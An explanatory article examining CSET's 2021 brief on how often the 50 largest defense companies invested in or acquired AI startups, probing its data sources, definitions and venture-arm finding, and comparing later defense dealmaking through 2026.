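# CSET's 2021 study of AI investment by the top global defense companies

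## What did the brief ask, and how did it count?

*Mapping the AI Investment Activities of Top Global Defense Companies* is a 2021 issue brief on how often the world's largest defense companies invest in or acquire companies that work on artificial intelligence (AI). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University that studies how new technologies affect security, published it. Ngor Luong, a CSET research analyst and an author of the brief, gave its main result in an interview with Federal News Network: 11 of the 50 largest defense companies had invested in or acquired AI companies between 2013 and 2020.

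CSET studied defense companies' AI investments because of how armed forces get their equipment. A ministry of defense usually gives the main contract for a tank or an aircraft to one large company, the prime contractor, which fits other suppliers' parts into the finished system. New technology therefore reaches many weapons only if a prime contractor puts it there. But commercial firms such as Google and Amazon are ahead in AI. CSET reasoned that a defense company that invested in commercial AI companies might bring their technology to the military, and might also gain on competitors that relied mostly on their own laboratories. Tom Temin, who interviewed Luong, suggested that the Pentagon could buy from startups directly. Luong answered that the largest defense companies still do the integrating.

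Deals of this kind are only one way for a defense company to acquire AI. The brief measures them because, as Luong put it, they are the approach "that we can actually observe". Most information about in-house R&D and partnerships with universities or subcontractors is in company records that CSET could not see.

Suppose that Pinpoint, a startup whose software identifies vehicles in aerial photographs, raises $20 million from five investors. One of them, a defense company called Harrow, puts in $4 million and receives 5 percent of the shares. This is an investment, because Harrow holds a minority stake and does not control Pinpoint. If Harrow later buys all of Pinpoint for $150 million, that is an acquisition, and Pinpoint's engineers then work for Harrow. Large companies can also invest in young companies through a corporate venture arm, which is a subsidiary or fund set up for that purpose.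 If Harrow had invested the $4 million through an arm called Harrow Ventures, the money would still have come from Harrow, but public records might list the deal only under the arm's name.

### Choosing the fifty companies

CSET selected the top 50 companies by military revenue, which covers arms and military services but not, for example, airliners. The selection depends a good deal on which ranking is used, because rankings at the time differed on China. CSET does not name a ranking in its summary of the brief.

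The trade publication Defense News included Chinese companies in its 2019 list for the first time since 2001, with eight in the top 25 and six of those in the top 15. The main rival list, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), left out Chinese companies in its edition covering the same year, 2018 (Fleurant, Kuimova et al., 2019, *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2018*). A top 50 would therefore include at least eight Chinese companies if drawn from the Defense News list and none if drawn from SIPRI's. SIPRI later added Chinese companies, and its ranking for 2020 has five, which made 13 percent of the Top 100's arms sales (SIPRI, 2021).

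The Chinese companies were hard to rank because they publish no figures for defense revenue. Asia Times reported that Defense News had two researchers who worked with the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London estimate them. Companies that don't disclose their military revenue may well not disclose stakes in AI startups either. If the brief's top 50 includes several of these companies, each one without a recorded deal counts as not investing in AI, even though it may have made deals that outsiders don't know about. That would lower the number of investing companies. It would also skew the brief's finding that the top 50 often chose American companies, since the missing deals would mostly be Chinese purchases of Chinese companies.

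### Finding their deals

CSET took its deal data from two commercial databases, Crunchbase and Refinitiv, according to the brief's chart credits. Both hold financial data on companies, including who has invested in them. The charts compare AI deals with non-AI deals, so CSET must have gathered the top 50 companies' purchases in general and then sorted them by whether the target was an AI company.

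The search had to cover subsidiaries as well as parents, because a search for "Boeing" alone could miss many investments made by its venture arm, HorizonX. Boeing launched HorizonX in 2017, and by August 2021 it held stakes in 40 companies, according to *Boeing, AE Industrial Partners Establish Aerospace Venture Fund* (Martin, 2021). CSET did look at venture arms, since the brief compares their investments with those of their parents. The search might still have missed less recognizable subsidiaries, which would lower the count.

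The count is also low because a database that relies on announcements and filings misses deals that both sides kept private. The number of such deals the top 50 made is unknown.

Unpublished prices are a separate problem because they lower the brief's dollar total but not its count of deals. The total is a disclosed value, meaning it includes only deals with a public price. CSET's earlier work on the same two databases suggests how much this could leave out. Zachary Arnold, a CSET research fellow, reported in Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape* that American AI companies attracted $25.2 billion in disclosed investment in 2019, or $47.5 billion with estimates for the deals that had no public price. If the top 50's deals followed the same pattern, their disclosed value would be a little over half of the real one. They may not, since a few large acquisitions,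 with or without a published price, could substantially change so small a total in either direction. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) explains that CSET has since added such estimates to its regular data on AI investment.

The investment total could also be too high. When Pinpoint announces its round, it may name the five investors and the $20 million total but not how much each one paid. If an analyst then records the whole $20 million under Harrow, that includes $16 million from other investors. CSET's summary does not explain how the brief treats shared rounds, so the disclosed value is best read as the total size of the deals that defense companies took part in, which could be well above what they spent.

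### Deciding what is an AI company

CSET already had a rule for which AI companies to count before the brief. In CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* (September 2020), Arnold, Ilya Rahkovsky and Tina Huang surveyed investment in AI companies worldwide. They counted for-profit businesses, including state-owned ones, that focus on AI and whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. A companion paper, *Privately Held AI Companies by Sector* (Mutis, 2020), gives a fuller definition, under which a company's products and services must "rely significantly on artificial intelligence", or it must make hardware specifically for developing or running AI. The stock exchange condition excludes giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, which do a lot of AI work alongside their other business.

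In practice, CSET applied the rule by searching business descriptions in Crunchbase and Refinitiv for AI terms and combinations of terms. In January 2020 the search returned 5,300 companies, 2,600 of them American. A company's AI work counted only if it showed in the description. Pinpoint would probably be included if its entry read "deep learning for aerial imagery", but might be missed if it read "aerial mapping software".

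In June 2021, Luong, Rebecca Gelles, Arnold and Jennifer Melot presented another CSET approach, the Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker (*PARAT*). This online tool shows how many AI research papers and patents a company has produced, and it covers publicly traded companies too. Its developers say "there's no one correct definition" of an AI company, and they let users decide how much activity is enough for their purpose. They also warn that PARAT is not exhaustive and that its sample may not represent the industry.

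The brief probably used the keyword rule. It draws on the same two databases as the 2020 survey and, like the survey, covers only privately held companies. *Mapping Defense Investment in AI*, an outside review of the brief by zhampel, describes it as a follow-up to that survey. PARAT's measures would also be a poor fit, because a young company can sell AI software for years without publishing a paper or filing a patent. But this evidence is circumstantial. CSET's summary doesn't include a definition or a list of keywords, and the analysts may have adjusted the rule or checked the targets by hand, which would be feasible with so few deals.

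A keyword rule wrongly counts deals involving companies that describe themselves as AI businesses because investors like the term, a problem that Arnold, Rahkovsky and Huang acknowledged as "AI hype". It also misses companies that work on AI but whose descriptions don't mention it, an error CSET has measured.

In *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* (2021), Arnold, Boisson and colleagues looked for Chinese AI companies without relying on database descriptions. They collected 235,000 Chinese-language documents, mostly news and web pages about technology and investment. One language model extracted organizations' names, and a second identified sentences in which an organization appeared to be doing something with AI. From about 30,000 names they selected 3,156 that looked promising, and human reviewers found 888 distinct companies among these. Nearly all of the companies,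 857, were in Crunchbase or a Chinese database called PEData, but only 184 had an AI label or an AI term in their description in either database.

To estimate how many of the remaining 704 companies were active in AI, the researchers checked 40 at random and found meaningful AI activity at 28. At that rate, a search by label and description would miss roughly 490 AI-active companies and find 184, little more than a quarter of the total.

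That fraction can't be applied directly to the brief. The test set a low bar for AI activity. The overlooked companies included a carmaker with an AI system in its vehicles and a maker of voice-controlled television sets, which few people would call AI companies and which CSET's own definition would probably exclude. Companies whose main business is AI are more likely to advertise it, though the test also overlooked Yunmu AI, whose core business is using AI to interpret video. The test also covered only Chinese companies and used PEData instead of Refinitiv. Arnold and colleagues expected American data to be "highly incomplete" as well, but had not yet tested it.

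Arnold and colleagues point out that a company with many products is less likely to get an AI label. Suppose Harrow buys a radar manufacturer mainly for its forty machine-learning engineers. The manufacturer's description mentions radar, so the purchase is counted as a non-AI deal. Defense companies have obvious reasons to buy firms like this one, which already know the military market. The brief could therefore miss a larger share of their AI purchases than a similar count would miss for an ordinary venture fund. The brief also covers only privately held companies, so it would leave out Harrow's purchase of a publicly traded AI firm, however much AI came with it.

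### The years 2013 to 2020

The brief covers deals from 2013 to 2020. Its conclusion, quoted in CSET's *Defense Companies Are Not Buying AI*, gives the starting point as "the major AI/ML breakthroughs in late 2012" (ML is machine learning, in which a program learns from examples). This presumably refers to AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin that autumn and led much of the field to adopt the same technique. The cutoff is sensible because, although it excludes AI companies that defense firms bought earlier, few of those would have been working with the methods that now matter.

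Over eight years, though, companies can change what they do while a database keeps a single description. Arnold and colleagues cite outdated descriptions as one reason AI companies go unnoticed. Conversely, a mapping company that Harrow backed in 2014 and that took up AI in 2019 may look in hindsight like an early AI investment.

Most of these errors lower the count, so the real number of AI deals is probably higher than the brief's. They should have less effect on the number of companies found to invest in AI, because a company needs only one recorded AI deal to be included. Suppose, for illustration, that the method misses half of all AI deals at random. The brief would then count half the true number of deals, but a company that made four would still have about a 94 percent chance of being included, compared with 50 percent for a company that made one. The companies wrongly recorded as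 not investing in AI would mostly be those that made very few AI deals, unless the records were sparse for the company as a whole, as with the Chinese state-owned firms.

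## How many AI companies did the top 50 invest in or buy?

Eleven of the top 50, or 22 percent, had at least one recorded deal with an AI company between 2013 and 2020. Ngor Luong, who wrote the brief with Rebecca Gelles and Melissa Flagg, told Federal News Network that the companies made 52 "investment transactions" in AI companies, with a disclosed value of about $1 billion. She also said that five defense companies acquired six AI companies.

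As a group, the top 50 averaged 6.5 investments and $125 million a year, or about $2.5 million per company. That average isn't typical of the companies, because 39 of the 50 had no recorded AI deal. The other 11 averaged about $11 million a year each and made about one investment every 20 months. Even among those 11, the number of investments could vary widely. If one company made 30, the other ten would have made about two each.

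### What the 52 and the $1 billion include

Luong did not say whether the 52 transactions include the six acquisitions, and CSET's summary of the brief does not make it clear. Her wording suggests that they don't, because the brief treats investment and acquisition as separate categories and she had already given a separate figure for acquisitions. But Temin had just remarked on the pace of "acquisition and investment" when he asked for the dollar value, so Luong may have been answering for both.

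Whether the 52 deals include the six acquisitions makes little difference to the count, which is 52 if they do and 58 if they don't. It could make a large difference to the money, because a whole company usually costs far more than a minority stake. In the earlier invented example, Harrow bought the startup Pinpoint for $150 million. Six acquisitions at that price would use up $900 million of the $1 billion, leaving about $2 million for each of the other 46 deals.

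The $1 billion may be the total of the funding rounds the defense companies joined, although Luong's phrasing suggests it was all their own money. If the top 50 typically supplied a fifth of each round, as Harrow did, and the total contains no acquisitions, they would have spent $200 million of their own over eight years, an average of $500,000 per company per year.

For these reasons, dividing $1 billion by 52 does not give the average deal size. The result, about $19 million, is too low if some of the 52 deals had no published price. If only half had one, the average for those 26 deals would be about $38 million. But $19 million may be much too high as a measure of what a defense company paid.

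### How small is $1 billion?

Marksteiner, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues (2021), in *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2020*, put the 100 largest companies' sales of arms and military services at $531 billion in 2020. The first 50 on their list account for about $460 billion of that, or $1 billion every 19 hours or so. By comparison, $125 million a year is roughly 0.03 percent of the 50 companies' arms sales. CSET's 50 may not be exactly the same companies, but the percentage would still be very small if a few were different, or if the $1 billion were doubled to allow for unpublished prices.

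The defense companies' other purchases are a fairer benchmark for their AI investments than sales are, because stakes in young companies are naturally cheap. In 2018 alone, according to Marksteiner and colleagues, General Dynamics bought the information technology provider CSRA for $9.7 billion and Northrop Grumman bought the space contractor Orbital ATK for about $9.2 billion. Each deal was worth more than nine times the whole group's disclosed AI total for eight years. The largest defense companies were therefore willing to buy other companies, but they spent the large sums on established government suppliers.

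The figure of 52 is best compared with everything else the top 50 bought or invested in over the same years. CSET charted those non-AI deals next to the AI ones, but its summary gives no numbers for them. If the top 50 made 2,000 other deals, 52 is a tiny share and they were passing over AI. If they made 300, AI was about 15 percent of their deals, and the main finding would be that defense companies seldom do deals with private companies of any kind.

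The top 50's investments were also small relative to total investment in AI companies. By Arnold's figures, disclosed investment in American AI companies in 2019 alone was about 25 times what the brief records for the top 50 over eight years.

### Were the targets mostly American?

CSET calls American AI companies the top 50's "primary" investment targets. This could mean that they got more than half of the deals or just more than any other country's companies. CSET also says that American AI companies were more likely to get investment from American defense companies than from foreign ones, and presents this as a partial answer to the concern that foreign companies exploit American innovation.

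Both findings are hard to interpret without a base rate, the share of American companies expected if investors ignored nationality. American companies made up 49 percent of those that CSET's keyword search returned in January 2020, so choosing 52 companies at random from that list would yield about 26 American ones. If the true figure was 28, the top 50 showed no real preference for American companies, whereas 45 would mean that they either preferred American companies or found more of them looking for money.

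The second finding is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the top 50 was American. Nineteen of the first 50 companies on SIPRI's list for 2020, or 38 percent, were American, but they made about 55 percent of the group's arms sales. If every company were equally likely to invest, most of the deals for American AI companies should have come from foreign defense companies, and the finding would suggest a preference for investing at home. If bigger companies invest more, which seems likely, an American majority is about what one would expect even without such a preference. Also, ten of the foreign companies were Chinese or Russian, and US sanctions and investment screening would have made it hard for many of them to take stakes in American AI companies even if they wanted to.

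The finding could arise without any home preference. If American defense companies made 32 of the 52 investments, foreign ones made the other 20, and both groups chose American targets three-quarters of the time, American AI companies would have received 24 investments from American defense companies and 15 from foreign ones. Detecting a home preference requires comparing the American share of each group's targets. CSET mentions a geographic breakdown of the defense companies and their targets, which might allow that comparison, but its summary doesn't include the breakdown.

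A defense company's nationality can be ambiguous. SIPRI assigns each company to the country of its headquarters, so BAE Systems is British, although its American subsidiary made about half of its $24 billion in arms sales in 2020. If that subsidiary invested in a Boston startup, the investment would count as foreign under SIPRI's rule but as American if classified by the subsidiary's nationality. With only 52 deals, a few such cases could change the result.

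### Have acquisitions picked up since?

The brief's data end in 2020, and two later counts of defense deals seem to contradict each other. Struta (2026), writing for the data company S&P Global, reported in March that defense mergers and acquisitions stalled in 2025, after declining from a peak in 2021. But the law firm White & Case's *Boots off the ground* (2026) reports that American deals rose 20 percent in 2025 to 18, and that their value nearly tripled to $4.6 billion. European deals rose 85 percent to 24, and their value more than doubled to $1.3 billion.

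Much of the contradiction arises because the sources count different things. Struta covers all aerospace and defense targets, including large mergers between established suppliers, and attributes the decline to most of those mergers having already happened. The article reports venture funding separately, at $29 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. White & Case counts acquisitions and funding rounds together. Its standout European transaction for 2025 is a €600 million funding round for Helsing, a German defense AI company. At 2025 exchange rates, that round is about half of the European total, and without it the total would be close to the 2024 level. An earlier White & Case article, *US and European defense dealmaking spikes amid climate of conflict*, also lists funding rounds for the space companies Impulse Space and Apex among its deals.

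Struta also uses a different baseline. It looks back to 2021, while White & Case compares 2025 with 2024, and a market can be up on last year but still below its peak. White & Case's totals are also small enough for one or two deals to make up most of the value. CACI International's $2.6 billion purchase of ARKA Group and Firefly Aerospace's $855 million purchase of SciTec probably account for three-quarters of the American value for 2025. The other 16 deals would then be worth less than the $1.7 billion recorded for all of 2024.

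Other counts vary just as widely. ION Analytics' *Drone deals soar as opportunities emerge beyond defense* counts 46 North American drone acquisitions in 2025, up from 29 the year before, though their total value fell from $6.2 billion to $5.2 billion. That is more than twice the number of deals White & Case finds in the whole American defense sector. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Aerospace & Defense Report* counts 80 private-equity deals in defense in the first half of 2026, against 20 a year earlier, but warns that the numbers are small. The buyers in private-equity deals are mostly investment funds, so this rise is weak evidence about defense companies.

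None of these sources repeats the brief's count, which would require identifying which buyers are among the largest defense companies and which targets are AI companies. Individual deals show that the largest companies still buy this kind of technology. CACI, 29th on SIPRI's 2020 list, bought ARKA, which combines space-based sensors with AI for analyzing geographic data. The price was more than twice the brief's disclosed total for all 50 companies over eight years, although a keyword search might well class ARKA as a sensor company and leave it out. In late 2026, Leonardo DRS, the American subsidiary of the Italian group Leonardo, completed its purchase of Raft, which makes mission software with AI functions (CPM Defence Network, *Leonardo DRS übernimmt Raft zum Ausbau von Missionssoftware und KI-gestützten Fähigkeiten*, 2026). This deal too would count as foreign or American depending on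 the rule used.

A defense company can also make several acquisitions without buying an AI company. Airbus (2026) lists three recent acquisition targets in its defense business, all cybersecurity firms: Infodas in Germany, Ultra Cyber in Britain and Quarkslab in France.

Some of the startups have also become buyers. Shield AI, an American maker of autonomous aircraft, agreed in November 2026 to acquire the radar maker Echodyne (Fletcher, *Shield AI to acquire radar maker Echodyne to bust drones*, 2026). A month earlier, the European missile and drone startup Destinus bought Perciv AI, a developer of radar software (Aviation Week, *Destinus Acquires Perciv AI, Deepening Vertical Integration*, 2026). A new count limited to the 50 largest companies would probably miss both deals, even though they bring technology into the defense industry just as a prime contractor's purchase would.

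### Recent investments in European companies

Large European defense companies now take stakes in European startups, sometimes in very large rounds. The clearest case is Airbus's investment in Quantum Systems, a Munich company that makes drones and their software. Airbus Defence and Space first invested in May 2025, according to Freshfields (2026), a law firm that advised it. The German electronics company Hensoldt also took part in that €160 million round, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Quantum Systems secures EUR 160 million to advance AI-driven aerial intelligence*. In July 2026 Quantum Systems raised another $1.2 billion at a valuation of about $8 billion. That was roughly eight times its valuation a year before, according to Rugamer and Ersen's *German drone maker Quantum Systems secures $1.2 billion funding*.

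This round shows why the brief's $1 billion is hard to interpret. Quantum Systems (2026) lists four co-leaders, Blackstone, Noteus, Airbus and Advent, and a group of other investors. A quarter of the round would be $300 million, but Airbus may have paid much less. Recording the entire round under Airbus would add more to the total than all of the top 50's investments over eight years.

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, joined a $175 million funding round in July 2026 for Kraken Technology Group, a British builder of uncrewed boats. The investment firm DTCP (2026) led the round and lists Rheinmetall as one of nine other backers. Rheinmetall also manufactures with Kraken in Germany. It has taken a stake in the Croatian robotics company DOK-ING too, according to White & Case.

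These stakes cross borders, which full acquisitions in defense seldom do. All the 2025 defense deals counted in McKinsey's *Defense* were domestic, and McKinsey attributes the shortage of cross-border deals to government scrutiny and the desire for national champions. If the same pressures applied to the purchases in the CSET brief, governments were responsible for some of the apparent preference for domestic companies.

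The German Marshall Fund's *Snapshot* puts total investment in European defense technology companies at nearly $9 billion in 2025, with about a third coming from American investors. But most of those investors may not be defense companies, and many of the targets may not be AI companies, so we can't tell from this figure whether the geographic pattern in CSET's brief has changed.

A count like CSET's would also miss some of the new European investment. In July 2026, Airbus agreed to become the anchor investor in E2D (Airbus, 2026), a fund launched by the venture firms AVP and Earlybird that aims to raise €500 million for European defense and dual-use technology companies. When E2D buys shares in an AI company, a database may list E2D, not Airbus, as the investor.

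## Do corporate venture arms lead defense companies to invest in AI?

The brief's second main finding is that defense companies with a corporate venture arm invested more in AI companies than those without one, and that the arms tended to make more AI investments than their parents did. Luong told Federal News Network that having an arm was "one major difference" between the defense companies that invested in AI and those that did not, and she suggested that other companies could explore setting one up. The brief's data are too limited to tell whether doing so would lead them to invest more in AI.

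The comparison behind the finding is narrower than Luong's remark. The study's chart, which The Dispatch reprinted, covers 11 companies with and without arms, presumably the 11 that had an AI deal. CSET's summary doesn't include figures for individual companies or the number of the 11 that had an arm. A chart of investors can show that those with arms invested more, but whether companies with arms are "far more likely" to invest in AI, as The Dispatch put it, also depends on how many of the other 39 companies had arms. If eight of the 11 investors and two of the other 39 had arms, eight of the 10 companies with arms would have a recorded AI investment, compared with three of the 40 without. If 20 of the other 39 had arms, 20 of the 28 companies with arms would have no recorded AI investment.

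It is also not very surprising that venture arms made more AI investments than their parents. Once an arm exists, its parent has little reason to buy minority stakes in startups itself. Arms also tend to publicize their investments, partly to attract other startups, so databases probably record their deals more completely than their parents' deals.

### How Lockheed Martin Ventures works

Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, set up its venture arm in 2007 with $100 million. Chris Moran, who then ran it, described its methods in Breaking Defense's *Lockheed Martin Ventures Scouts Next-Gen AI/ML Tech* in August 2020. The arm's staff met Lockheed's business units each year to agree on which technologies to look for. The 18 focus areas at the time included AI, rocket propulsion and quantum science. A team of about six then scouted 700 to 1,000 startups a year and invested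 in about ten.

The venture arms take small stakes. In 2016, Lockheed expected to invest $1 million to $5 million in each startup at an early funding stage, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design. Other investors usually supply much of the money in a round. For example, Censer (2020) reported in *Lockheed Martin Ventures invests in series A round for CalypsoAI* that the venture firm Paladin Capital Group led a $13 million round for the AI company CalypsoAI in 2020, and that Lockheed's venture arm took part.

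Moran (2020), in *The win-win of corporate backed funds*, explains why Lockheed's venture arm prefers minority stakes. A startup that Lockheed doesn't control can still sell to the rest of the defense industry, and Lockheed mainly wants long-term suppliers rather than acquisitions. Moran was writing to attract startups, though, and Defence Matters' *Defence Primes Put Record Capital into Start-ups* (2026) warns that even a minority stake may give the investor preferential access or restrict the startup's future deals.

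After investing in a startup, Lockheed Martin's venture arm tries to find it a customer inside the company. It holds an annual "demo day", where its startups present their products to Lockheed's engineers. At the 2026 demo day, 18 startups spent two days with Lockheed's engineers, executives and customers, according to Lockheed Martin's *Investing in the Future* (2026). A business unit that likes a product might license the software, pay for a service or eventually hire the startup as a subcontractor. In 2020 the portfolio included Fiddler, an AI company whose software helps people understand how a neural network reached a decision. Lockheed wanted the software because operators are reluctant to trust an autonomous system when they can't find out why it made a decision.

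Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that by April 2026 its venture arm had invested more than $500 million in over 120 companies. More than 60 of them, about half, had become Lockheed suppliers, with contracts worth over $750 million. Some of those companies might have won the contracts without the investment.

Purchases seem to be much rarer. The best-documented is that of Terran Orbital, a maker of small satellites. Lockheed's venture arm invested in the company in 2017, 2020 and 2022, according to Lockheed Martin (2024). GovConWire's *Lockheed Closes Terran Orbital Purchase* reports that Lockheed ordered 36 satellite buses, the main bodies of satellites, from the company in October 2023. Lockheed completed its purchase of Terran Orbital a year later for about $450 million, according to SpaceNews. Because the brief's count stops in 2020, it would include the first two investments but not the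 order or the purchase.

### Does the arm cause the investment?

Corporate venture arms plausibly lead defense companies to invest in AI, because they have the staff and budget to look at 1,000 startups a year and buy $3 million stakes. The people who negotiate a defense company's billion-dollar mergers are unlikely to spend time on a stake that small, and they certainly won't look at that many startups.

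But companies already keen on startups are also the most likely to create venture arms. Suppose a company called Harrow decides in 2016 that it needs AI from outside, and opens a venture arm that makes eight AI investments by 2020. Harrow's mergers department might have made six of them anyway. The arm would then account for only two extra investments, but comparing Harrow with a company that had no arm and no AI deals would suggest it accounted for all eight. Size could mislead in the same way, since the largest companies can most easily afford both an arm and many investments. Ruling out these explanations would require comparing companies of similar size and enthusiasm for startups, some with arms and some without, and eleven companies are too few for that.

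Lockheed's history suggests that having a venture arm is not enough to make a company invest. Its arm existed throughout the eight years the brief covers, but it had been "dormant for a few years" when Lockheed hired Moran to revive it in June 2016 (Erwin 2017). Over the following year, the arm put close to $20 million into startups. Lockheed presumably hired Moran because it had become more interested in startups, so the investments that followed may not show that a properly staffed arm makes a difference.

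Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting and technology contractor, also seems to have been interested before it had a fund. Brian MacCarthy, who manages its venture arm, said in Axios' *Future of Defense* (2025) that the company was "putting our money where our mouth was" when it announced the fund in 2022. It had already noticed that startups with good technology were struggling to get into major military programs.

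The most systematic evidence on why companies open venture arms comes from outside the defense industry. Ma (2020), in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, studied 381 arms started by publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2006. Companies tended to open them after their own innovation had declined. When a company's patent applications fell by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary, its chance of opening an arm that year rose by about 26 percent. When the quality of its patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by one standard deviation, the chance rose by 34 percent. Poor management might have caused both the decline and the decision to open an arm, so Ma also looked at declines that occurred because a company's existing knowledge had gone out of date, and found the same link.

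If defense companies behave similarly, one whose laboratories had fallen behind in AI would have had a reason to invest in AI startups with or without an arm. That is a reason to doubt that arms alone explain the brief's finding. Arms may still be useful, since the investments Ma studied apparently passed on knowledge. After investing in a startup, parent companies became more likely to cite its patents in their own, while closely matched competitors did not. But the parents might have made the same investments without an arm. Patents may also be a poor measure of innovation at defense companies, which keep much of their work secret.

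### What comparison could separate the two explanations?

A better test would follow the same companies before and after they opened a venture arm. The brief's period includes at least two suitable cases. Airbus opened Airbus Ventures in January 2016 with $150 million (Vanian, 2016, *Airbus’ Venture Capital Arm Lands in Silicon Valley*). Fortune (2017) reported the first investments by Boeing's HorizonX in April 2017.

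Investment in AI was growing generally in those years, so a rise at Airbus after 2016 would not be enough to show that its venture arm caused the increase. An estimate of the arm's effect would have to subtract the rise at similar companies that never opened one. If Harrow went from one AI investment in the four years before its arm to seven in the four years after, while comparable companies went from one to three, the estimated effect would be six minus two, or four investments. A fall in Harrow's direct investments when the arm opened could mean that the arm only took over deals the parent used to make.

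Even this estimate would be too high if Harrow opened the arm just as its interest in AI was rising. The best test would be a company that gained or lost an arm for reasons unrelated to AI. Boeing might come close, because in 2021 it handed HorizonX over to AE Industrial Partners, a private equity firm that, as Kim Moore reports, now manages the fund. If Boeing's other investments in AI startups didn't grow enough to replace those made through HorizonX, that would be some evidence that the arm had led Boeing to invest more in AI. But Boeing was also losing billions of dollars around that time, which could have reduced its investments anyway.

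Any such test would need to record when each arm was active. Half of the arms in Ma's sample lasted about four years or less, so a company could open and close one within the brief's eight years. Lockheed's arm would have to count as inactive for part of that period. It can also be unclear whether a company has an arm at all. Washington Technology's *Lockheed boosts its venture investment fund to $1B* (2026) lists RTX, L3Harris and Northrop Grumman among contractors that have made venture investments "to varying degrees".

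### Venture investment since the brief

Corporate money was already common in AI startups when CSET studied the defense companies. In another paper, from about late 2020, CSET found that 71 percent of top American AI startups had at least one corporate investor. GV, formerly Google Ventures, was the most active, followed by the chipmaker Intel. The 71 percent figure can overstate the role of corporations, which made up only 16 percent of the investors in these startups. If a startup has seven investors and each has a 16 percent chance of being a corporation, the chance that at least one is a corporation is about 70 percent. Still, AI startups were clearly willing to take corporate money, so a general reluctance can't explain why defense companies made so few deals. Some founders may have objected to military investors in particular.

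Defense companies now take part in much more startup funding. By July 2026, the large ones had joined rounds worth a record $4.1 billion that year, according to Dealroom data reported by the Financial Times. Chivers (2026), in *Defense giants invest record $4.1B in startups*, wrote that the companies had "piled" this sum into startups, which suggests the money was all theirs. But Defence Matters and IO+'s *Traditional defense companies invest frequently in tech startups* (2026) both describe it as the total value of the rounds they joined, including other investors' money. If the total includes the $1.2 billion round for Quantum Systems that Airbus co-led in July, that round makes up 29 percent of it.

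The $4.1 billion therefore can't be compared directly with the brief's $1 billion, which may or may not include other investors' money. The two figures also cover different startups. Dealroom counts military startups of all kinds, including missile makers that do little with AI, while the brief counts AI companies whether or not they do military work, so it could include one that sells only to banks. The $4.1 billion does show growth by Dealroom's own measure, but some of that may come from startups raising larger rounds, with the defense companies' share no bigger than before.

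Companies' own commitments avoid the problem of shared rounds, but they are plans rather than spending. In April 2026 Lockheed raised the capacity of its venture fund from $400 million to $1 billion, to be used over an unspecified period. The amount it has already invested is easier to interpret. *Collaboration in the AI Era* (Smith 2024) gives a total of more than $300 million in 2024, and the total was more than $500 million by April 2026, which suggests about $100 million a year. That is close to the $125 million a year that the brief records for AI deals by all of the top 50, but Lockheed also invests in companies that make rockets, semiconductors and advanced materials.

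Booz Allen tripled its venture commitment to $300 million in October 2025 and plans 20 to 25 deals over five years, an average of $12 million to $15 million each if it spends all the money on them. Its investments already include Scout AI. But the larger budget may not lead to more investments in AI companies, because the four areas its executives singled out for new investments were manufacturing near the front line, command systems for space, quantum technology and simulated test ranges.

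Some companies invest in outside funds instead. Airbus is backing E2D, and BAE Systems has committed €50 million, split equally between funds run by the investment firms Lakestar and Expeditions.

Lockheed's venture arm stands out among investors in defense startups. The NatSec100 is an annual list of the top 100 venture-backed companies in defense and dual-use technology, according to Silicon Valley Defense Group's *2025 NatSec100* (2025). Lockheed had backed 14 of the companies on the 2026 list, according to Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026). That is one fewer than the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and far fewer than the 33 backed by In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit fund that invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies. The list isn't limited to AI, and includes makers of nuclear batteries and lunar rovers. Together, the listed companies received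 only 0.5 percent of the Pentagon's contract obligations in the previous year. That share probably leaves out their work as subcontractors to companies like Lockheed, which is the kind of business a venture arm tries to create.

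## How else does AI reach defense companies and militaries?

CSET cautions that making few deals is "not equivalent to the absence of AI capabilities". Large defense companies may develop AI themselves or hire AI firms as subcontractors for individual projects. They may also have made few deals because they thought AI too immature for weapons systems or were unwilling to risk early-stage investment.

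These explanations imply different amounts of AI. A company that builds AI or subcontracts for it could have plenty without appearing in the brief's count, while one that considers AI immature probably has little. A company that avoids startups because of the financial risk could have a lot or a little. Luong told Federal News Network that both the Pentagon and the companies have the internal data needed to study the other routes.

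### Why might the companies make so few deals?

The best evidence of in-house development would be records of how much each company spends on AI projects and how many engineers work on them. Only the companies have complete records, since published accounts rarely separate AI from other research. CSET's PARAT tool gives outsiders a partial view.

Defense companies may not pay for much AI research themselves. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, says in *Why Is the U.S. Defense Industrial Base So Isolated* that defense companies keep their own R&D spending low because they know the Pentagon will cover most of the cost of developing the weapons it wants. Their engineers could still be doing a lot of AI work on Pentagon contracts, in which case the Pentagon would have records of it too.

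The evidence for subcontracts would be a list of each prime contractor's suppliers and what they supplied. Temin suggested that defense companies might invest little to keep their subcontracting options open, and Luong said she didn't know. The idea makes sense, because if Harrow hires Pinpoint instead of investing in it, Harrow can use Pinpoint's software in one drone and a competitor's in the next.

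But prime contractors may not have hired many AI startups either. In *Ending Innovation Tourism*, a CSET paper on how the Pentagon adopts new technology, Flagg and Corrigan (2021) write that prime contractors prefer subcontractors they already know, and that many small companies fear a prime contractor will steal their intellectual property. The paper gives no figures for how often this fear prevents a deal, and the fear would matter less to a supplier the size of Microsoft.

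Doubts about maturity would show up in test results and in design decisions where engineers considered an AI component and rejected it. The companies and the Pentagon offices that run each weapons program have those records. The doubts may well have been justified, since battlefield equipment has to meet much higher standards than commercial products. But they explain a lack of AI in missiles better than a lack of investment, because venture investors routinely fund technology that isn't ready. Lockheed's venture arm, for example, was already looking for quantum startups in 2020.

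The investment proposals a company turned down would show its reluctance to take risks, but outsiders never see them. Deal databases allow a partial test. If the companies often bought stakes in young startups outside AI, a general dislike of early-stage risk can't explain why they avoided AI. CSET collected the non-AI deals, so it could run this test if its data include the stage of each funding round.

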